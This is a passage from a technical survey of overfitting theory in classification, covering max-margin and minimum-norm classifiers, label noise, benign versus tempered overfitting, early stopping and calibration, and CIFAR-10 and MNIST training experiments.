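Training continues after the first gradient step. If all inputs were exactly perpendicular and had the same length R, the classifier Σ yᵢxᵢ/R² would give every training example a signed score of exactly 1. It would be both the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent finds with the square loss, and the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches with the logistic loss.

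In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) proved that the two solutions still coincide for Gaussian inputs that are only nearly perpendicular. The minimum-norm solution is Xᵀa, with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. By the KKT conditions, it is also the max-margin classifier if each coefficient aᵢ has the same sign as the label yᵢ. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The coefficients are then close to a multiple of the labels, so the signs agree and every training example is a support vector.

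If the noise is equally strong in all directions and there are more than 10n ln n + n − 1 dimensions, then with probability at least 1 − 2/n, training eventually reaches the same classifier with the square loss as with the logistic loss. For 100 examples, this requires about 4,700 dimensions.

The two solutions also coincide in the worked example, but they differ somewhat from the result of the first gradient step. A wrongly labelled example needs a larger coefficient to offset the signal from all the others. If we ignore the random overlaps between noise vectors, its coefficient is about 1.23/10,000, compared with 0.77/10,000 for a correctly labelled example. This difference raises the error on new inputs from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

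The margin bound for linear classifiers gives no useful guarantee here. For perpendicular inputs of length R, the weights Σ yᵢxᵢ/R² have length √n/R, so the normalised margin γ is R/√n. The main term of the bound, 2R/(γ√n), is then 2, or 200%, for any number of dimensions and any labels. Muthukumar and colleagues also ran simulations in which they added dimensions to two kinds of data. The normalised margin grew in both, but the test error rose when the extra dimensions were pure noise and fell when each was another noisy measurement of the quantity that determined the class.

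So in these models the max-margin classifier can have a low error because of how the data divide into a direction that all examples share and many directions that they do not. The size of the classifier's margin does not explain the low error.

### Why classification can succeed where regression fails

The same minimum-norm solution can fail at predicting a number and still succeed at predicting its sign. To explain this, Muthukumar and colleagues considered data in which a single feature determines both the number and the class. They split the solution into two quantities:

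- **Survival** is the fraction of the true feature's weight that the solution retains.
- **Contamination** is the typical size of what all the other features add to the score of a new input.

For Gaussian inputs, if the target has variance 1, the errors are

squared error = (1 − survival)² + contamination²,

classification error = ½ − (1/π)·arctan(survival/contamination).

Regression requires the survival to be close to 1 and the contamination close to 0. Classification only requires the survival to be much larger than the contamination, because shrinking both by the same factor leaves every predicted label unchanged.

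Interpolation causes this kind of shrinkage. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a simple regression model in which one direction has variance 100 and determines the target, and 50,000 other directions have variance 1. Within those 50,000 directions, the training inputs are exactly perpendicular to each other. An interpolating solution made from the training inputs fits each target partly through the shared direction and partly through a direction unique to that example. With n training examples, the survival is 100n/(100n + 50,000), which is small when n is small because the example-specific directions then account for most of the fit.

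The table applies the formulas to this model. Always predicting zero would give a squared error of 1.

| Training examples | Survival | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 9.7% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

With 50 examples, the solution is barely better at regression than always predicting zero, but it gets the sign right 90% of the time. The contamination is small because it is spread over 50,000 directions, whose contributions mostly cancel at a new input. With 500 examples, mislabeling one in ten lowers the survival from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises the classification error from 3.2% to 5.7%. The solution still fits every label, including the wrong ones.

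Muthukumar and colleagues turned this into a theorem with three regimes. In one version, there are n^1.5 features, of which √n are strong and the rest have a variance of about 1. The true class depends on the strong features. As n grows, the outcome depends on how fast the variance of the strong features grows:

- If it grows faster than √n, both regression and classification succeed.
- If it grows more slowly than √n but faster than n^(1/4), regression does no better than always predicting zero, while the classification error relative to the true classes goes to zero.
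- If it grows more slowly than n^(1/4), classification also fails and ends up at chance level.

Randomly flipping labels does not change these limits as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The theorem is about the minimum-norm solution, and the proof requires more than n² features to extend the middle regime to the max-margin classifier. In simulations with 529 examples and 12,167 features, all the training examples became support vectors under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

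This result goes further than the sign argument for the hard-margin condition, which required an estimate close to the average label at every input. In the middle regime the estimate is far too small almost everywhere, but it usually has the right sign.

### Two-layer networks trained by gradient descent

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* that a nonlinear network can also fit wrong labels with little harm. Their data have two classes centred at μ and −μ, as in the worked example, with Gaussian or similarly well-behaved noise. A small share η of the labels may be wrong, and an adversary may choose which ones.

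The network has one hidden layer of any width. Its neurons use a smoothed leaky ReLU, which reduces negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, so that every neuron always passes on some gradient. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the hidden layer from small random weights, while the output weights stay fixed. The main assumptions, with C an unspecified large constant and logarithms of the failure probability left out, are:

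- The number of dimensions p is at least C times the larger of n‖μ‖² and n² log n.
- The squared distance ‖μ‖² is at least C log n.
- The noise rate η is at most 1/C.
- The steps and the starting weights are small enough.

After enough steps, the network classifies every training example as labelled, and with high probability its test error is at most

η + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

The second term is negligible when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p, as in the linear example. If the wrong labels are random, no method can do better on such data except by improving the constant in the exponent.

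The main step of the proof shows that the pulls of the training examples stay balanced. In general, examples with low scores can come to dominate the gradient, and wrongly labelled examples tend to have low scores. But when inputs are nearly perpendicular, an example's score depends mostly on its own pull. If the score falls behind the others, the pull grows stronger and raises it again. The largest pull therefore never exceeds a constant multiple of the smallest. As long as few labels are wrong, the correctly labelled majority then determines how the network classifies new inputs.

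This proof follows the network throughout training, without using margin maximization. Frei, Vardi and colleagues use margin maximization in their proof for ordinary leaky ReLU networks trained by gradient flow. For deep networks in general, a KKT point of the margin problem can have a much smaller margin than the optimum. But Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove that when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and of similar length, the network at every KKT point has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients sᵢ of similar size. That classifier is therefore close to the simple sum in the worked example, whatever the starting weights or the width, even if the KKT point is not optimal.

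The amount of label noise the theorem allows depends on the leak a, which is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs. The theorem allows up to 49% wrong labels for a linear classifier, and a fraction of up to 0.49a² for a leaky ReLU network. This is about 12% with a leak of 0.5 and about 0.5% with a leak of 0.1. The theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which has no leak.

These are the clearest cases in which the first two steps of the margin argument work together for a network that fits wrong labels. However, the best classifier for data with two opposite centres is linear, and the trained leaky ReLU network also has a linear boundary, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where a network outperforms a linear classifier.

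### Fewer dimensions, other noise distributions and a bias term

The worked example does not meet the assumptions of these network theorems. With 100 examples, n² log n is about 46,000, more than four times the example's 10,000 dimensions. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) reduces the required dimension to a constant multiple of n. It studies two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss and shows that their weights are at most a constant factor longer than those of the max-margin linear classifier.

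Short weights favour the shared signal because one direction can fit all the correctly labelled examples. Suppose the inputs have length 1, the signal accounts for a share s of their squared length, and k of the n labels are wrong. Fitting every example through its own noise direction requires weights with a squared length of about n. Using the signal for the correctly labelled examples and noise directions only for the others requires about 1/s + 4k. The signal adds 1/s, and each wrong label adds about 4 because its noise direction must change a score of −1 to +1. With 1,000 examples, 100 wrong labels and s = 0.05, the squared length is about 1,000 for the first option and 20 + 400 = 420 for the second.

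Karhadkar and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign when s is at least of order 1/k. When s is at most of order 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, the error on new inputs is at least one eighth, even if all the test labels are correct.

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) relaxes the assumptions about the noise for max-margin linear classifiers. The inputs no longer need to have similar lengths, and the noise may produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian would, but the noise vectors must be nearly perpendicular. The drawback of these weaker assumptions is that even in the most favourable case the general theorem covers, noise of equal strength in all directions requires about n³ dimensions.

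Their analysis assumes that the boundary passes through the origin. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extended it to classifiers with a constant term by adding an input that always equals 1. All examples share this input, so their noise vectors are slightly further from perpendicular, and more dimensions may be needed. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the original requirement on the number of dimensions is enough. Otherwise the extra requirement can be stricter, especially with wrong labels, though Kondo notes that it may be an artifact of the proof.

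For noise of equal strength in all directions, Kondo bounds the excess error by a constant times

ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴).

Moving the classes further apart shrinks the last two terms but not the first, which appears only when some labels are wrong. It also pushes the classifier's output on mislabeled examples further toward their true class, so fitting the wrong labels takes larger corrections in the noise directions. Only increasing the number of dimensions per example makes these corrections harmless.

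*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory for linear regression to measures of weight size other than the Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) studies models that combine two kinds of input, including cases where only one of them would lead to benign overfitting on its own. It defines benign overfitting separately for regression and classification, because overfitting can be benign for one and not the other.

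### How far the assumptions are from image and text data

Common image datasets have far too many examples for these theorems. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 images. Even with C = 1, the requirement of n² log n dimensions would mean about 27 billion numbers per image, and 3,072 dimensions would be enough for only about 30 images. The weaker requirement of Karhadkar and colleagues would allow at most a few thousand images. Text is no closer to meeting these requirements, because language models represent each token (a word or part of one) by a vector of thousands of numbers and train on vastly more tokens than a vector has numbers.

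Real inputs are also far from perpendicular. Two photographs usually share large areas of similar brightness, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variation lies in relatively few directions. A wide network computes many more features than there are pixels, but all of them are functions of the same pixels. Muthukumar and colleagues assume Gaussian features in their theorems, which do not cover such dependence. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett leave open whether a network can overfit benignly when the number of examples is smaller than the number of parameters but larger than the input dimension, as is usual in practice.

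Most benign-overfitting theorems let the number of dimensions grow with the number of examples, whereas in a real task the dimension is fixed and only the dataset grows. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) makes the same criticism of work on neural networks. With the dimension fixed, Mallinar and colleagues find that interpolation is tempered for several common kernels, including those that describe very wide ReLU networks. They also find in experiments that interpolating image networks are tempered. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU network kernels, the excess squared error shrinks only in proportion to one over the dimension, so a higher dimension reduces the harm but does not remove it.

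High dimension also does not guarantee that fitting wrong labels does little harm. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) prove that for some Gaussian mixtures with flipped labels, an interpolating linear classifier can need exponentially more examples than one trained by early-stopped gradient descent to reach the same excess error.

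## Solvable models in which fitting wrong labels does harm and stopping early helps

Fitting wrong labels does little harm when each training example has a direction that other examples barely share. In low dimension no such directions exist, so a wrong label also changes predictions for nearby inputs. Harm can also occur in high dimension if there are only slightly more directions than examples or if a few directions carry most of the variation.

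### Wrong labels on a line

Suppose 100 training points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the true class is positive everywhere, and ten scattered points have the wrong label. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, each training point determines the prediction on the stretch of line closest to it, which is about 0.01 long, so the ten wrong labels make the prediction wrong on about 10% of the line. With 10,000 points and 1,000 wrong labels, each stretch is about 0.0001 long, but there are 100 times as many wrong labels, so the total is still about 10%. The rule therefore misclassifies about 10% of new points, measured against their true classes, which corresponds to the 18% error on noisy test labels given earlier.

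Networks that maximise the margin behave similarly on such data. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the hidden layer. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true class is always positive, and each label is wrong with probability p. The main theorem covers every KKT point of the margin problem, and so every limit of gradient flow that starts from a perfect fit. With enough data, the error relative to the true classes lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p, so overfitting is tempered. This holds for any width at which the network can fit the labels.

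If the KKT point is also a local optimum, the error is proportional to p. Kornowski and colleagues explain this using a wrongly labelled point with a correctly labelled one on either side. They show that a locally optimal network gives the wrongly labelled point a score of −1 and the next point a score of +1, with a straight line in between. The score therefore crosses zero halfway between them, where the nearest-neighbour rule also switches class.

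*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* extends this kind of geometric argument to smooth functions in any fixed dimension. The theorem applies to functions that match all the noisy targets exactly and are nearly as smooth as possible, measured by a norm that includes their derivatives. Such a function cannot return to the true values immediately around a noisy training point, so it is also wrong in a region near that point. With more data, these regions shrink but become more numerous, and the excess loss stays above a positive constant.

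This result concerns exact matches to numerical targets and a certain range of smoothness norms, so it doesn't directly cover max-margin networks. The same paper also cites work showing an exception in a related setting, where kernel regression with a suitable kernel width can interpolate and still approach the best possible predictor.

Tempered overfitting can occur without very low dimension or gradient descent. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) analysed deep networks with binary weights and inputs, considering both the smallest network that fits all the labels and one chosen at random from those that do. If label flips occur independently with probability ε, the test error of both is close to 2ε(1 − ε), as for the nearest-neighbour rule. The result requires the number of examples to be well above d² log d, where d is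 the input dimension, and, if the inputs are uniformly distributed, well below 2^(d/2). For d = 50, these limits are about 14,000 and 34 million.

### From tempered to benign as the dimension grows

Kornowski and colleagues also studied the opposite extreme, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in high dimensions. The true class is still always positive. Overfitting is benign if the share of wrong labels is below some constant and the dimension is at least on the order of the square of the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes a KKT point whose weight vector is at most a constant factor longer than that of the max-margin network.

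The bias terms are essential to the proof. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the hidden neurons respond to it almost only through their biases. The network's score on new inputs is therefore close to a constant, and the network classifies them correctly if this constant is positive. When few labels are wrong, a positive constant allows shorter weights, because it fits all the correct labels at once and only the wrong ones need directions of their own. The shared signal in leaky ReLU networks had the same advantage.

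Without biases, reaching a KKT point does not guarantee a low error. Kornowski and colleagues prove that if the training inputs are exactly perpendicular and k of them have wrong labels, some KKT point has an error of at least ½ − 1/2^k. With ten wrong labels the bound is 49.9%, even in a very wide network. In the leaky ReLU theorem of Frei, Vardi and colleagues, every KKT point overfits benignly. The bound rules out a direct counterpart of that theorem for ordinary ReLU networks on these data.

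Kornowski and colleagues found a gradual change in experiments at intermediate dimensions. They trained networks on 500 or 2,000 examples until the networks fitted every label. When the dimension was low relative to the number of examples, the error grew roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. As the dimension rose, the error approached zero, first for small shares of wrong labels. With 500 examples, networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden neurons had almost the same errors, and adding a third layer also made little difference.

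The high-dimensional theorem covers a very easy task, because the best classifier gives the same answer for every input. Kornowski and colleagues leave open what happens in other tasks and in fixed dimensions above one.

### Logistic regression at convergence

Early stopping is most useful when the labels are uncertain even for an ideal classifier. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a logistic model,

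P(y = +1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x·w*)),

where w* is the vector of true weights. The true score x·w* has a bounded standard deviation, so many inputs have label probabilities near one half. If the standard deviation is 1, the Bayes error is about 32%. With at least as many directions as examples, the training data are nevertheless separable, and gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction.

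As in the earlier examples, the test loss grows without limit along with the weights. The model's estimated probabilities, 1/(1 + e^(−x·w)), are also wrong at convergence. They tend to 0 or 1 for almost every input, although the true probability may be 0.6. Wu and colleagues prove that the calibration error, defined as the mean squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant.

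Suppose again that the true score has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier with exactly the right direction and infinitely long weights has a calibration error of about 0.12, even though it makes the best possible decisions. A classifier that estimates a probability of one half for every input has a calibration error of only about 0.04, but it cannot tell the classes apart.

Early-stopped gradient descent avoids both problems. Wu and colleagues prove that with a suitable stopping time, the excess loss, the calibration error and the excess classification error all go to zero as the number of examples grows. The main idea is easiest to see for gradient flow from zero:

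1. Let u be any fixed weight vector, such as w*, and L the training loss. The quantity ½‖w − u‖² changes at the rate −∇L(w)·(w − u). Because the loss is convex, this is at most L(u) − L(w).
2. While the training loss is higher at w than at u, this rate is negative, so w moves towards u.
3. The distance to u starts at ‖u‖, so until the losses are equal it is at most ‖u‖, and w is at most twice as long as u.

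If training stops at that point, the training loss is as low as that of the true weights, and the weight vector still has a small norm. Standard bounds for such vectors then keep the test loss close to the training loss.

Stopping early works much like adding an explicit penalty. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of gradient descent with step size η to the weights that minimise the training loss plus ½λ‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt). The angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45°, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

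### A lower bound for every linear interpolator

Rescaling the weights would make the loss finite, but it wouldn't change the classification error. Wu and colleagues therefore also bounded the error of every linear classifier that fits all the training labels, including the max-margin classifier. They assume the true rule depends on k directions, where k is small compared with the number of examples n, and the total number of directions, d, is on the order of n log n.

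To follow the proof, we can rescale the inputs so that every direction has variance 1, which doesn't affect whether a classifier can fit the labels. We then take a weight vector of length 1, with length s in the k informative directions and length r in the others.

1. Because the labels are noisy, any rule that uses only the informative directions gives a fixed share of the training examples a signed score of −0.4s or lower.
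2. The other directions have to raise all these scores above zero. If there are q such examples, the other directions can add at most about r√(2d/q) to all of them.
3. So r/s must be at least about 0.4√(q/(2d)). Since q is a fixed share of n, this is of the order of √(n/d).
4. The length r tilts the classifier away from the true rule. A small tilt of angle θ changes the decision on a share of inputs proportional to θ. Their labels are close to coin flips, so each changed decision costs an amount proportional to θ. The excess error is therefore proportional to θ², which is at least of the order of n/d.

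With d of the order of n log n, this gives a lower bound of order 1/log n. Wu and colleagues state a stronger bound, of order 1/√(log n). However, in the last step of the printed proof they assume that 1 − 1/√(1 + a) is at least a constant multiple of √a. For small a it is only about a/2, so the proof as written supports only a bound of order 1/log n.

Both versions mean that interpolation needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error. If the lower bound on the excess error is of order 1/log n, halving it requires squaring the number of examples. If the constant were 1, the bound would be 10% at about 22,000 examples and 5% at about 485 million. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples. If the true weights and the total variance of the inputs stay bounded, halving the target excess error requires at most about 16 times as many examples, ignoring logarithms.

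In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, Wu and colleagues gave the i-th coordinate a variance of 1/i² and made the true rule depend equally on the first 100 coordinates. The Bayes error is about 29%, so a perfect fit has to match about 290 labels that go against the more probable class. The 1,900 uninformative coordinates account for about 0.6% of the total variance. Both the excess loss and the excess classification error became small during training, then rose as the classifier approached a perfect fit.

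The bound applies even to the best interpolating classifier, and most are worse. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) analyses logistic and Gaussian mixture models with a fixed signal strength and many more dimensions than examples, and proves that all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolating linear classifiers have nearly the same error. In a wide range of settings, gradient descent finds a classifier with lower error than this typical one. Its implicit regularization therefore helps in these models, although it doesn't remove the harm done by fitting every label.

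### Gaussian mixtures with flipped labels

In the logistic model, labels are uncertain mainly near the boundary. Buna and colleagues instead studied two overlapping Gaussian classes with centres μ and −μ, where each label is flipped with probability p at any distance from the boundary. The logistic loss then corresponds to the wrong model of the label probabilities, but the best classifier is still linear, with weights w* = Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian noise.

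They stop gradient descent when the weights first reach four times the length of w*. If the variances of the noise directions fall off quickly enough, no method can improve on the resulting excess error by more than a constant factor for the hardest choice of μ in the class they consider. When the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−2a), with a above ½, the excess error is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). When the variances fall exponentially, it is of order (log n)/n.

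These fast rates depend on a new link between loss and error. Under the standard bound, the excess classification error is at most proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees an excess error of at most about 0.01, ignoring constants. Buna and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers near the optimum in this model, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess loss, which improves the guarantee in the example to about 0.0001.

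They also prove a lower bound of order n/d for every interpolating linear classifier, without assuming that the true rule depends on only a few directions. The table compares this bound with the early-stopping rate for a = 1. The constants are unknown, so only the changes down each column are meaningful.

| Examples n | Interpolation lower bound, d = n log n | Interpolation lower bound, d = n² | Early stopping, a = 1 |
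|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 |

Their simulations used 972 training examples in 3,888 dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. Whether the variances decayed polynomially or exponentially, the excess error first fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit.

### Why the harmful and benign cases are compatible

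The table also shows why these lower bounds don't contradict the theorems on benign overfitting. With n² dimensions, the lower bound is only of order 1/n, so it doesn't rule out a very low error. It doesn't guarantee one either, because it gives no upper bound on the error of any particular interpolator. For Gaussian mixtures, the benign overfitting theorems also let the classes move apart as the dimension grows, or otherwise require a strong signal, whereas these lower bounds hold the signal strength fixed.

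The harm also depends on how the variance is spread across directions. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) shows that the max-margin classifier can come close to the Bayes error when the variances fall slowly and the true rule depends little on the low-variance directions. Many low-variance directions can then absorb the wrong labels. The variances fall fast in the simulations of Wu and Buna and their colleagues. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin classifier's excess error may stay above a constant in that case, which would be worse than their bound for all interpolators.

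The definition of benign overfitting is also permissive, since it only requires the excess error to reach zero eventually, even if that takes an enormous number of examples. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers* (2022) gives an example with a max-margin classifier in which the size of the weights is the sum of their absolute values. When a constant share of the labels is wrong, its prediction error goes to zero only at a logarithmic rate. Penalised classifiers that don't interpolate reach a rate of about 1/√n, up to factors that depend on the dimension and on how many features matter.

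### A boundary between stopping early and training to the end

Some kernel methods do best when they fit every wrong label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, calculated exactly when this happens in a model with the square loss. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. A linear rule determines the true classes, but a fraction ε of the training labels are set by coin flips, so about half of these are wrong.

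The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁, which can learn the rule, and a higher-order part of strength μ⋆. In high dimension, the higher-order part acts as if each training example had a private direction, which lets the method fit any labels. At the end of gradient flow, the method matches every training label, but on new inputs it predicts the same classes as a linear ridge regression with penalty

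b = μ⋆²/μ₁².

The higher-order part therefore works as a built-in penalty on the linear part. The best value of this penalty is

b_c = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is the variance in the labels that the linear rule cannot explain, divided by the variance that it can. If b is below b_c, the built-in penalty is too weak, and early stopping helps by adding more regularization. If b is equal to b_c or above it, the test error falls until the end of training.

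| Share of wrong training labels | Share of coin-flip labels, ε | Early stopping helps if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 3.36 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 8.82 |

The boundary doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension, although the size of the benefit does. For one kernel, with b about 1.89, early stopping helps when more than about 13% of the labels are wrong. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's contours for this kernel mark gains of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

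When b equals b_c, the interpolating solution has lower error than any other kernel in the family achieves at any stopping time. If b is smaller, adding an explicit ridge penalty to make up the difference reaches the same optimum, while early stopping only comes close. These comparisons are relative, so the error may still be well above the Bayes error. They also use the square loss, and the max-margin classifier may behave differently.

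### Choosing when to stop

All the stopping times in these proofs depend on information that a practitioner doesn't have. Wu and colleagues use the training loss of the true weights or of a simplified version of them, Buna and colleagues use the length of the true weights, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová choose the time with the lowest true test error. The theorems show that a good stopping time exists without giving a way to find it. Buna and colleagues note that rules based only on the data are best understood for regression, and that extending their guarantees to noisy classification with the logistic loss is harder.

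People usually choose when to stop training by watching the loss on held-out data, but this can give a poor stopping time for classification. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how well the scores would distinguish the classes if ideally calibrated. In a high-dimensional model of penalised logistic regression, they prove that the two errors are lowest at different penalty strengths, so the penalty that minimises the total loss minimises neither.

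They recommend stopping training when refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards. To estimate refinement error, they use temperature scaling, which multiplies all the scores by a single number chosen to minimise the held-out loss, and record the loss that remains. Temperature scaling can correct overconfident probabilities, but not the errors that arise when wrong labels tilt the classifier's direction.

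## Training experiments that vary network size, training time and label noise

In solvable models, fitting wrong labels can leave a classifier's accuracy almost unchanged or remove most of it, depending on how the inputs are distributed. Real images do not meet the assumptions of these models, so the effect on a practical network has to be measured. Researchers have studied it by training networks that differ in size, training time or the share of wrong labels.

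### Network size in the 2018 experiments

To support the margin argument, Poggio and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained each network for 70 epochs on the cross-entropy loss, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 100 images and no weight decay. As the number of weights grew past the number of training images, the test loss rose but the classification error did not change.

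The error curve stayed flat when a polynomial of degree 10 replaced every ReLU. Networks with these activations are not homogeneous, so the flat curve does not seem to depend on homogeneity, which most of the later margin proofs require. The CIFAR-10 networks also used batch normalisation, which those proofs exclude.

The margin argument predicts a flat error curve, but a flat curve does not show that the margin is the cause. Poggio and colleagues plotted the loss and the error at each width, but not the margin. They trained for 70 epochs, or 35,000 steps, and at the logarithmic rate proved for linear classifiers, a classifier can still be far from its maximum margin by then. Compressibility is one rival explanation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that among networks with similar training loss, the larger ones can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter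 description can specify them.

In another run, Poggio and colleagues trained a network with 188,810 parameters on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the square loss, and the classification error did overfit. This does not contradict the argument, because gradient descent on the square loss need not find the max-margin solution, even for linear classifiers. However, the small training set may matter more than the loss, because a polynomial network trained with the square loss on all 50,000 images behaved much like the networks trained with cross-entropy.

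In the experiment described earlier, Poggio and colleagues repeatedly added noise to the weights of a trained network. The noise in each layer had a standard deviation one quarter that of the layer's weights. The test loss kept growing, whereas without the noise it rose only slightly.

They compared this with a linear model that fits a degree-30 polynomial to nine points on a sine curve. In the linear model, gradient descent undoes the part of each disturbance that changes the fit to the training points and leaves the rest. The leftover parts add up like a random walk, so their total length should grow with the square root of the number of disturbances. The network's behaviour is consistent with this account. This suggests that weights with almost the same training loss can have very different test losses, but it does not explain why undisturbed training reaches one of the better solutions.

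### Training time on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Soudry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a constant step size. Their measurements at six points in training, given in the table, show the effect of training time.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
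| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, as the linear theory predicts. Their length increased by 6.7 while the number of epochs grew eightfold, from 50 to 400, and by 7.2 while it grew tenfold, from 400 to 4,000. The training loss fell faster than the predicted 1/t, shrinking by a factor of about 67 instead of 10 between epochs 400 and 4,000.

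The network made its remaining mistakes with much more confidence as the held-out loss rose. Even if misclassified images accounted for the entire loss, their average loss would have been only 4.2 at epoch 50, compared with 13.3 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13.3 means the network assigns the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

The fall of 0.2 percentage points in held-out error after epoch 400 could be chance variation within a single run, since the error had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200. The caption of a plot of the same experiment gives a different final error, 8.3%.

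The network may not have reached the stage that the proofs for deep networks describe. For the cross-entropy loss, those proofs apply once the losses of all the training examples add up to less than ln 2, or about 0.69. After 4,000 epochs the network made no training errors, but its average loss of 0.00003 over 50,000 training images adds up to 1.5, which is still above that threshold.

### Margin and accuracy in the same training run

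Lyu and Li measured the margin directly in 2019. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST using stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.01. The network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, but the normalised margin kept growing and was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. The values are small because Lyu and Li divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

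To speed up this growth, Lyu and Li also tried a rule that sets the step size to α divided by the current training loss. If the loss falls during an epoch, the rule raises α by 15%. Otherwise it lowers α by about 7% and repeats the epoch. With this rule the network fitted the data in about 20 epochs, and after 10,000 epochs its margin was more than six times as large as with the fixed step size. The training loss became so small that they had to rewrite the loss calculation to keep the computer from rounding it to zero.

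The table follows one network, without bias terms after the first layer, trained with the faster rule.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold, while the test error rose from 0.7% to 0.9%, or about 20 more misclassified images out of 10,000. This increase is too small to show that a larger margin does harm, and an error of 0.7% leaves little room for improvement. CIFAR-10 leaves more room, but the margin of a 14-layer network also grew a lot there while its test accuracy changed only slightly.

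These measurements are evidence against the second step of the margin argument, at least for this definition of the margin and for training beyond a perfect fit. They do not rule out that the margin matters earlier in training, because even the first network in the table classified every training image correctly. Lyu and Li left explaining the gap between the margin bounds and the measured errors to future work. They did find that after longer training, an attacker generally had to change an image more to make the network misclassify it.

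### Double descent near the interpolation threshold

Widening the networks did not increase the classification error in the 2018 experiments. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that widening can increase it when some labels are wrong. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at many widths. They trained most of these networks for 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser and data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. To create label noise, they assigned random incorrect labels to a fixed share of the training images.

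On CIFAR-10 with 15% or 20% wrong labels, test error showed double descent as networks became wider. It peaked near the interpolation threshold, where a network can only just fit its training data. More wrong labels, more images or data augmentation made the data harder to fit and moved the peak towards larger networks.

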